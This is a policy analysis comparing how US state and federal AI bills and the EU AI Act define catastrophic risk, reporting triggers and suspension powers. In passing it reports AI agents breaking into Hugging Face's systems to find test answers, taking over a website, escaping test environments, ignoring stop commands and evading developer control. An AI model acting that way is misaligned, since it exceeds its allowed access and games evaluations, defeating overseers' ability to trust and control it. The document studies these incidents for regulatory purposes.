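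There is a reasonable case for this, although it looks perverse. Existing institutions have experience with incidents that kill 40 people. Police investigate, victims' families sue and regulators change the rules. A disaster with 1,000 deaths could overwhelm hospitals, and society can't safely wait for a few such disasters to learn how to prevent them. Expected harm doesn't reflect this difference, because one disaster with 1,000 deaths counts the same as 1,000 accidents with one death each.

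The argument is weaker if Model B's incidents keep happening. Ten incidents that each killed 40 people would kill 400 in total, but none would pass the severity threshold. If a developer knows that such deaths are almost certain, that also seems like information a disclosure law should make it reveal.

Expected harm has its own problem with very unlikely disasters, because nobody has enough experience of them to know which probability estimate is right. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths has an expected toll of 1,000, which would outweigh both models in the table, but the expected toll falls to one death if the true probability is one in a billion.

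### What is hard to estimate

The method's results depend on the accuracy of its inputs, and for cyberattacks even the existing level of harm is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. That total is a lower bound, but an auditor who used it would start from a figure about 30 times smaller. The global estimate includes spending on defense, which SB 53 doesn't count as property damage, and leaves out stolen intellectual property, which SB 53 may count.

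The effect of AI is even harder to measure. The best public evidence that Anterola and colleagues found comes from a simulated corporate network in which AI agents try to complete a 32-step attack. The simulation gives repeatable results, but real companies have staff who may notice an intruder, and real criminals choose their targets. A model that finishes half the steps therefore doesn't necessarily have a 50 percent chance of succeeding in a real attack.

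Anterola and colleagues used their own illustrative estimates for the number of attacks, the chance of success and the effect of restricted access. They consider the evidence weakest for the last of these. This is a serious gap, because a developer could make a dangerous model look acceptable by assuming that its access controls work very well. They also assume that an attacker's skill doesn't affect the chance of success at each stage, though a skilled group is likely to do better at every stage.

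Their central calculations also assume that a model can increase the number of attacks and how often they succeed, but not the harm from each successful attack. This simplification is reasonable for ordinary ransomware, but a law about catastrophes is mainly concerned with the possibility that AI makes a single attack much larger. The general form of their equation can account for larger attacks, if someone can supply the numbers.

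Biological weapons are the hardest case. Anterola and colleagues applied the same structure to them and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any numerical threshold, so they listed the missing evidence.

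## Proposals to change the definition or use it for other purposes

Developers and members of Congress have proposed changes to frontier AI law, most of them since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Some would drop California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion and have developers monitor or report warning signs. Others would keep the figures but use them to decide when the government may stop a company from using its model. In early December, Congress still had no clear consensus on which ideas a final law could include, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

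| Proposal | Trigger | Consequence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 | Conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information | Monitoring during training and evaluation | A request, with no known amending bill |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | For suspension, a foreseeable and imminent risk above California's figures | A federal judge can suspend the model | Private draft |
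| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | For disclosure, a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident; for suspension, an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Publication, audits and incident reports; the Commerce Department can suspend the model | In a House committee, with one sponsor rewriting it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Dangerous behavior or capabilities, with no casualty or dollar figure | A confidential report within seven days | Introduced in the House |
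| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic harm that an AI system can cause | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in the House |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Failure to take "reasonable" precautions | Proof on request, government testing, possible court orders | Under negotiation |

### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to watch for "potential serious incidents", which OpenAI defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

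This trigger has no casualty or dollar threshold. Because of the word "could", it might also cover an attack that the target blocks. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify, since the agents got past the company's security to look for the answers to a test.

The trigger is narrow in other ways. If an agent wiped a hospital's records without reading or copying them, the hospital could argue that it had lost essential information, but the developer could reply that nothing confidential had leaked. The trigger also leaves out a model that attacks its own developer's systems. OpenAI dealt with that danger separately by asking for stronger cybersecurity to prevent models from getting around internal controls.

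OpenAI's published wording requires monitoring but doesn't mention reporting. If the legislature adopted only that wording, a developer could detect and record an attack and still have no duty to tell Cal OES, because SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident would stay the same. Monitoring would help the state indirectly, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and the attorney general could subpoena the monitoring records. But for the state to learn of such attacks routinely, the legislature would have to add them to the list of reportable incidents.

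The Next Web reported that OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session and that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Newsom signed an AI law on September 9, but The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes it as setting rules for independent auditors. His November recommendations still included wider incident reporting, which suggests the legislature had not yet made that change.

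Monitoring could be expensive. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. Legislators could limit the duty to large frontier developers, but a smaller company's model can also break into a network. Nathan Calvin of Encode made fun of OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 but welcomed its request for more regulation. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

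### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, the press reported that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft federal bill. The draft uses California's figures for suspending a model, but its testing and disclosure duties are separate and don't depend on a finding that disaster is close. Developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and tell the Commerce Department about major safety incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

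The draft builds on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June, which would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that has not yet sold anything. Under SB 53, such a company counts as a smaller frontier developer and does not have to publish a framework, unless it has other revenue.

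Reuters, citing Politico, reported that under the rule the government would be able to block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The rule omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which California's definition includes. The government might therefore be unable to block a model that reliably taught amateurs to make nerve gas, even if everyone agreed that an attack was imminent.

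The word "imminent" also makes the suspension rule much narrower than SB 53, which covers "foreseeable and material" risks. Suppose evaluators think there is a 5 percent chance that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon within three years. That risk is plausibly material, but a judge might not call it imminent if nobody knows of an attack in preparation. People who plan such attacks usually hide them, so evidence that an attack is imminent might arrive very late.

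Part of the draft's disclosure system uses the suspension trigger. Independent evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department of any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours of completing an assessment. They would not have to give this notice for a serious but more distant danger, though the developer might have to publish that danger elsewhere. The 72 hours would not start until the assessment was over, even if an evaluator found an imminent danger in the first week of a two-month assessment.

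Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., could order the suspension. The draft expressly bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling the proposals "sensible policies" that Congress should act on. Anthropic would not comment on how lawmakers had received them.

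### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, including the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the single-incident rule, but is broader because of two changes to the weapons pathway.

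First, the FRONTIER Act adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons. California's definition excludes a $2 billion attack in which a hacker directs the model, because a human is in charge. Under the FRONTIER Act, that attack could count if the model helped the hacker develop a cyber weapon, a term the bill doesn't define. Second, the bill replaces California's "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available", so even fairly basic help could count if the information was hard to find.

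The bill changes incident reporting more. Developers would have to report theft of model weights and loss of control even if no one was killed or injured. A developer would have 72 hours to report after it has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify as a loss of control, and many of the more than 80 losses of control alleged in California's complaint against OpenAI might too. The bill doesn't define "loss of control" either, so a developer might have to report an agent that ignored a stop command for two seconds.

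A violation of the disclosure rules could cost up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A report 30 days late could therefore cost up to $30 million. Under SB 53, it is unclear whether that delay would count as one violation or 30.

The largest developers would also have to hire licensed organizations to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines this risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The comparison includes all of the benefits but excludes harms below the threshold. If a model was likely to enable 20 separate attacks that each caused $300 million in damage, the evaluator could leave the entire $6 billion out of the comparison.

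Suspension requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is a chance of future harm, the risk can be "present" even if the harm is years away. On a literal reading, almost any model that poses a catastrophic risk would also pose an imminent one. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but the Commerce Department could use the literal reading to defend an early suspension order.

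According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after warning the developer and giving it a chance to fix the problem. The order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

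Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, a judge would have to agree before the suspension began. A mistaken FRONTIER Act order could shut down a safe model for weeks before a court reviewed the order. But if a model was already attacking power stations, waiting for a judge could do more harm than wrongly suspending a safe one.

The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and add disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

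Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also allow the government to stop a model. The secretary of homeland security would make that decision after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), who is one of the bill's two sponsors, describes it as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the power as applying when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. The secretary could act before anyone was hurt under the first description, but might have to wait for an incident under the second.

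### Reporting dangerous behavior

Obernolte and Trahan kept California's threshold, but Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, left it out of his US House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). CNA reported that he introduced the bill before the Hugging Face breach became public and called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9477.

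A developer would have to report within seven days if it knew or reasonably believed that one of its covered models had done any of several things. They include trying to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems. The developer would also have to report:

- the theft of model weights, or an attempted theft with a credible chance of success;
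- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research in ways that could endanger national security or public safety.

A developer might therefore have to report a dangerous capability even if the model had never misused it. OpenAI would probably have had to report Astra's hacking ability when the company discovered it. California's incident categories don't cover capabilities.

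The bill also covers near misses, but only those in which luck or another outside circumstance prevented the harm. Suppose a model gives a user working instructions for a nerve agent, and the user gives up because he can't buy one of the ingredients. The developer would have to report this if an attack had been reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk. If the developer's own filter had blocked the instructions, the near-miss rule would not apply.

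Like SB 53, the bill excludes behavior that occurs in tests designed to produce it, but its exclusion is harder to qualify for. It applies only if the test is the sole cause of the behavior, the model is not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate how the model would act once deployed. A developer that caught a model lying in a test would therefore have to consider whether the model might also lie to customers.

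The bill still relies on judgment, because several categories require a "serious" risk to national security or public safety without a numerical threshold. The Commerce Department would decide which models the law covers. It could also add new kinds of incident by regulation, so the definition could change without a new act of Congress.

In return for such extensive reporting, the bill would bar courts from admitting the reports as evidence against the developer, and bar any government from using the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty. Someone could still sue over the underlying incident using evidence from another source. Failing to report could cost a developer up to $2 million a day.

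The nearest equivalent in the Senate is S. 2938, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would set up a federal testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that don't comply, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Biometric Update reports that the tests would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and "scheming behavior". The government would look for these dangers itself instead of waiting for developers to report them. Senator Maria Cantwell has also published a policy framework, not a bill, that would require developers to promptly report material incidents such as loss of control over agents.

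### The Senate's duty of care

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a revision of S. 3312, a 2023 bill, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their draft would create a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask companies to prove that they were meeting this duty and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", according to its article *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

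A duty of care doesn't need a severity threshold, because reasonable care usually depends on how likely and how bad the harm is. A developer might have to take cheap precautions even against a danger that could hurt only five people, and more expensive ones if it could hurt 5,000. But Thune said in July that the bill would address "catastrophic risks". If the final text limits the duty to catastrophic risks as California defines them, a developer would have no duty under the bill to prevent an attack that could injure only 40 people, even if the precaution were cheap.

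On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. In November, Cruz still hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Even if they do, President Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

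### Liability

The threshold could also limit when victims can sue. For example, a law might protect a developer from claims over a catastrophe if the developer had published and followed a framework. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Incident Reporting Act contains such a rule, and public accounts of Anthropic's draft don't mention one.

Other pending bills, which are not specific to catastrophes, would make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products. According to Reason (2025), a developer could be liable for harm caused by its lack of reasonable care, including emotional distress. A single user could therefore sue over distress that would be irrelevant under SB 53. Crowell & Moring list two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, that would create a right to sue over hacking by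 AI agents.

### One national definition

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, contains a federal preemption clause, which would override state laws by preventing states from imposing their own duties on audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The bill would immediately broaden the definition used for incident reporting. Developers would have to report loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which none of the three states requires. But states could not expand their reporting requirements later. California could not add new triggers, and New York's office would probably lose its power to consider additional reporting requirements. Congress would have to pass another law to change the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, because the bill gives federal officials no power to change either.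 Officials could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, which would exempt more companies, but they could not lower them.

Obernolte's office wants a uniform standard to avoid what it calls a "patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on the same three subjects. The Senate negotiators have discussed blocking states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. OpenAI has supported compatible state laws that could eventually become a national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants that standard to be mandatory and to include a way to pause development.

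Others want Congress to set minimum rules that states can exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organizations asked Senate leaders for this (ARI, 2026). They also want the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards. Similarly, Trahan's rewritten bill would reportedly override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law.

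That approach requires someone to decide which law is stricter. Suppose a state required developers to report cyberattacks that could injure 10 people, but gave them 15 days. Its trigger could be broader than the federal one, but its deadline much looser. If a court compared whole laws, it might strike down the broader trigger along with the looser deadline. If it compared them clause by clause, developers could face a mixture of federal and state rules, which is what supporters of preemption want to avoid.

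### Different costs of error

California uses its figures to decide what a company must disclose. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would also use them to decide when the government can stop a model. A mistake does far more harm in the second case, because an unnecessary suspension could cut off millions of users and cost a company much of its revenue, whereas an unnecessary report wastes some staff time.

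Suppose, for example, that a model might carry out an attack that does $1 billion in damage. A report costs $50,000 to prepare and gives officials a 10 percent chance of preventing the attack. If the chance of an attack is *p*, the report prevents an expected loss of *p* × 10% × $1 billion, so it is worth its cost if *p* is above 1 in 2,000. A suspension would certainly prevent the attack but would cost the developer and its customers $500 million, so it is worth its cost only if *p* is above 1 in 2. The severity is the same in both cases, but the probability needed to justify the suspension is 1,000 times higher.

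Requiring a risk to be "imminent" before a suspension is meant to address this difference, but these calculations depend on how likely the harm is, not how soon it would happen. A nearly certain attack next year may be a better reason to suspend a model than an unlikely one tomorrow.

A threshold can cause a different kind of mistake in liability, where the harm has already happened and the law has to decide who pays for it. If a law allowed claims only when an incident injured more than 50 people, the victims of an incident that injured 40 would bear the cost themselves. If it instead protected developers from claims above that figure, the victims of the largest disasters would be the least likely to be compensated.

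Using the same definition for disclosure and suspension also gives developers a reason to find less risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that published an assessment saying its model posed a catastrophic risk would have given the Commerce Department much of the case for suspending the model. The company could avoid this by setting its capability thresholds so high that it rarely reached that conclusion. The AI Incident Reporting Act reduces this problem by restricting how governments can use the reports. But a regulator that learned from a report that a company had been careless could then have to find the evidence again elsewhere before it could penalize the company.

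## Narrow or broad: what the cases show

Frontier AI laws and bills differ in how much harm must be at stake and how soon a developer must report it. The table compares eight of them. The final New York and Illinois laws share a row with SB 53 because their definitions were copied from it.

| Law or bill | Severity threshold | Pathways | Likelihood | Trigger for an incident report | Main consequences |
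|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | "Mass casualties" or $500 million | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, unsupervised crimes, comparable harms | "Unreasonable risk" | A warning sign that demonstrably raises the risk | Ban on risky releases, liability, reports |
| RAISE Act, first version (New York) | 100 people or $1 billion | Weapons, unsupervised crimes | "Unreasonable risk"; for human attacks, also a "probable consequence" | Critical harm or a warning sign | Ban on risky deployment, reports |
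| SB 53 and the final New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattacks and some crimes, evasion of control | "Foreseeable and material" | Actual harm in three of four categories | Published frameworks, risk summaries, reports |
| EU AI Act | No figure | Open-ended, with four compulsory risks in the Code of Practice | Probability combined with severity | Mostly actual harm, including a single death | Detailed reports to the AI Office |
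| FRONTIER Act (Congress, pending) | California's figures | California's, plus cyber weapons | Close to California's; "imminent" for suspension | Includes weight theft and loss of control without injury | Reports, audits, suspension |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Congress, pending) | No figure | Dangerous behavior and capabilities | "Serious" risk in several categories | The behavior or capability itself | Confidential report within seven days |

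All eight cover help with weapons of mass destruction and at least some cyberattacks. They differ on whether an attack counts when a human directs it and whether anyone has to get hurt before the developer reports.

A definition can be narrow in the harms it covers or in how late it applies, and the two don't always go together. SB 1047 was about mass casualties, but the theft of a model's weights could have started its 72-hour reporting deadline before anyone was hurt. The EU's rules cover a single death but mostly apply only after it happens. People who favor narrow definitions tend to talk about the size and kind of harm, while their critics tend to talk about timing, so each side often doesn't answer the other's main point.

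### The case for a narrow definition

One argument for a narrow definition is legal certainty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reprints a September letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The groups wanted a "brightline threshold" for when the law protects a whistleblower, because researchers often disagree about which experiments are risky. SB 53's casualty and damage figures are the closest it comes to a bright line, but they are exact only after an incident. Before one, a developer has to predict whether an attack could injure 51 people or only 49. The trade groups called the bill's language "inherently subjective" even with the figures in it.

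Another argument for a narrow law is that it keeps attention on the worst dangers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment and for basing its rules on demonstrated risks. It warns that quarterly summaries, due even when nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real risks. Cal OES, California's emergency services office, similarly said that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The US government has gone further and actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears overregulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

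OpenAI's record gives a rough idea of how many extra reports a broader trigger might produce. California's complaint alleges that the company told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control during testing. If 15 developers each reported 80 cases in a year, officials would receive 1,200 reports. Reviewing them at five hours each would take 6,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people. The state could afford three people, but it might struggle to find three who can tell which cases matter.

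Supporters of narrow definitions also worry about penalizing companies that test carefully. A developer that runs more tests finds more problems, so under a broad trigger it files more reports and may look more dangerous than a careless competitor. Anthropic found its three break-ins only because it went back through its test logs. The trade groups objected that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error could punish developers acting in good faith, and asked for at least 60 days to fix mistakes before any penalty. A legislature could address this reasonable concern by protecting companies that report, without narrowing the reporting requirement.

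The argument about smaller firms is weaker. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* claimed that New York's RAISE Act would "crush small startups with compliance burdens". But *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) describes the bill as mainly concerning models that cost $100 million or more to train, and few startups can spend that much. The final state laws put most of their heavier duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. These size tests would protect small firms just as well if the definition of harm were broader.

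The industry doesn't agree on the size tests either. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it spared smaller companies. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that small companies can build equally risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They wanted the law to focus on a model's risk, and to say that a developer isn't responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. A broader incident definition would make the question of responsibility for modified models more pressing, because a developer often can't see what others do with a modified copy.

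Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, has a more basic objection. He argues that the real danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons comes from access to the materials, so a law about models regulates the wrong thing. His argument is a reason to doubt the weapons pathway, but it doesn't apply to cyberattacks, which need no dangerous materials.

### The case for a broader one

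Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers report only mass deaths or enormous damage, the state learns little that it and the public wouldn't already know. Events since May 2026 support their argument. OpenAI's agents took over a German website that month, but the public didn't hear about it until September. The alleged 80 losses of control became public through a lawsuit. The German case could stay unknown for so long partly because nobody is known to have been hurt, whereas a disaster that killed 60 people would have been in the news the same day.

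The Hugging Face breach is a less convincing example, because both companies announced it within days and a legal duty to report it might have added only detail. But the detail matters, because Arnold and Llerena list several things officials would need to know to judge how worrying the breach was, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. SB 53's reporting form has no questions on any of these points.

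They advise that the more a disclosure demands of developers, the narrower its trigger should be. A brief notice takes little work, so the law can require one for many kinds of events, while the narrow categories in today's laws would suit more demanding disclosures. If an agent left its test environment and did no damage, for example, the developer might send the state two paragraphs. If the agent then shut down a hospital's computers, the developer would owe a full account of the escape, its detection, and the changes it would make before restarting the test.

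Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think loss of control or deception should be enough to require a report, but neither should be necessary. This standard fits the purpose of reporting better than a casualty figure does, but it would be harder to enforce. A company whose agents often escape could say that it expected the latest escape, which would be hard to disprove in court. A list of specific events would work better as a legal duty, with "unexpected" as a guide for whoever updates the list.

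Some critics of SB 53 raise a problem that a broader definition wouldn't solve. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough." If nobody checks, a company could ignore a broad duty as easily as a narrow one. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues write that California will need both to strengthen independent evaluation and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

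### A test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues examined how the choice of trigger affects which events a reporting system catches. They reduced 27 considerations from AI regulation, incident databases and other fields to eight criteria, which they arranged as a flowchart. The flowchart leads to one of three responses to an incident: escalation for international coordination, an alert to share information or offer support, or no action.

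They then applied the flowchart to ten incidents. For each, they asked whether the criteria would have triggered a response, at which step, and based on what evidence available at the time. They also changed individual facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed. Five incidents qualified for escalation and two for an alert, while three were discarded. The last column below shows how California's law would apply to six of the ten, based on the facts in the paper.

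| Incident | Result in the test | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up spying on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Probably not, since there are no known injuries |
| Grok users make thousands of sexualized deepfakes an hour | Escalate | No, because this isn't a listed pathway |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Probably not, since there is no single incident or listed pathway |
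| Researchers find an exposed database with 1.5 million access tokens at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | No, because no model did anything on the list |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert | Probably not, since there are no known injuries |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unconfirmed | Discard | No, on the known facts |

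The other two escalated cases were Russian influence operations, which also fall outside California's pathways. So California would probably not have required a report on any of the seven incidents escalated or flagged in the test. That isn't always a fault in the law. The exposed database, for example, was an ordinary security failure at a platform, and a frontier developer might not have known about it.

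Gomez and colleagues also found that a duty that begins with injury depends on information the developer often doesn't have, because the injury happens outside its systems. Whoever sees the injury may not know that a model was involved. The criteria address this by requiring immediate escalation of weapons help, stolen weights and loss of control, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

The paper supports early triggers for these three events, but it can't show how many false alarms they would cause. The researchers chose ten serious or notable incidents, so the sample includes none of the harmless glitches that officials would receive many reports about. The researchers also acknowledge that other assessors might judge the same cases differently.

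Even these broad criteria left out a case that many people would want officials to hear about. OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case didn't meet the criteria because AI had not helped cause the attack.

### Discrimination and other everyday harms

Some critics object to the emphasis on catastrophe itself. Gomez and colleagues point out that thresholds favor harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, over harms that are diffuse or fall mainly on marginalized groups. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that bias, deepfakes and privacy violations had already affected people, while loss of control was still a subject of scientific debate. On that evidence, a law that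 covers risks like loss of control but not these existing harms seems to have its priorities reversed. The EU's definition includes fundamental rights, so it can cover discrimination.

The usual reply is that other laws deal with these harms. For example, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes California privacy rules that require businesses using automated systems for significant decisions about jobs, housing, education or financial services to notify people and let them opt out. These rules apply to the business that makes the decision, which usually knows more than the model's developer about who was turned down and why. The reply is fairly convincing for discrimination in hiring or lending.

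It is less convincing for harm that comes from the model's ordinary conversations, because only the developer can see the pattern. California has a law on companion chatbots, but OpenAI's figure of about 500,000 users a week with serious risk factors came from its own research. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Both companies published their findings, but they measured different things, so the results are not comparable.

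Adding these harms to the definition of catastrophic risk wouldn't work well, because they don't begin or end at a particular moment. If any user's distress triggered a report, the duty to report would never end. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from financial regulation, in which banks track fraud losses against a normal level and escalate when losses exceed it. OpenAI's figure amounted to about 0.07 percent of weekly users. If that were the normal level and a new model doubled it, the developer would have to report the increase of about 500,000 people. Companies would first have to agree on what to measure and then measure it continuously. These requirements would need a separate law or a separate part of the law, and the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion could stay the same.

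### What compliance costs

Most published cost estimates concern hours of paperwork, and none of those below separates incident reporting from other duties.

| Rule | Estimate | Who estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal rule on quarterly reports about advanced models | 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 per company if it covers 15 | US Commerce Department |
| Same rule | 280, 380 and 1,140 hours per company in the first year | ChatGPT, Grok and Claude |
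| Early version of New York's RAISE Act | 1,070 to 2,810 hours per company in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Several chatbots |
| July 2025 version of SB 53 | About $2 million a year for the state, including eight staff | California Department of Justice |

Rinehart got the chatbot figures by asking the models to read the rules and estimate the hours. He concludes that official estimates are probably too low, but for the federal rule, only Claude's figure was much higher than the official one. Grok's was close to it, and ChatGPT's was lower. Chatbots also have no record of what companies spent, so these figures are closer to informed guesses than to measurements.

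Official estimates aren't very reliable either. Rinehart cites a 2018 federal audit of 200 paperwork estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the Commerce Department that an estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low.

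Even the highest figure, 2,810 hours, is small for the companies concerned. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California cost study, it comes to about $283,000, less than 0.06 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the heavier state duties begin. The early New York bill also required audits and five years of record-keeping, so a simple incident report would account for only part of the total.

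Searching for incidents costs far more than reporting them. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day looking for further cases in its training and test data, so one day of searching cost more than the highest estimate for a year of paperwork. A broader definition might add little to this cost if a careful company would search anyway, but it would add a lot if it required developers to look for kinds of harm they don't currently monitor.

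The state's costs also look modest. The $2 million estimate in the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) was for a version of the bill that made more events reportable than the final law does, including every theft of model weights. The estimate also covered investigations and enforcement. But the Department of Justice said it couldn't absorb the cost without new funding, and the analysis doesn't include the number of reports the department expected.

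Covering everyday harms could cost much more because many more businesses would be involved. California's economists estimated that the privacy rules on automated decisions would cost about $835 million in the first year. Those rules could apply to tens of thousands of businesses, while the Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The number of companies a law covers affects its total cost far more than its definition of harm does, so a broad definition that applies to a dozen developers could still be cheap.

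### Near misses, bank losses and data breaches

Supporters of earlier triggers often cite aviation. According to Gomez and colleagues, international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle. A near miss can reveal the same fault as a collision, without any deaths.

The comparison with aviation holds only partly. Aviation authorities can measure how close two aircraft came, but there is no agreed way to measure how close an escaped agent came to causing a disaster. California's law also lacks the no-blame principle. A developer that reports an incident might reveal that it broke its own safety framework, which can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to the aviation model because it would limit how courts and regulators could use the reports.

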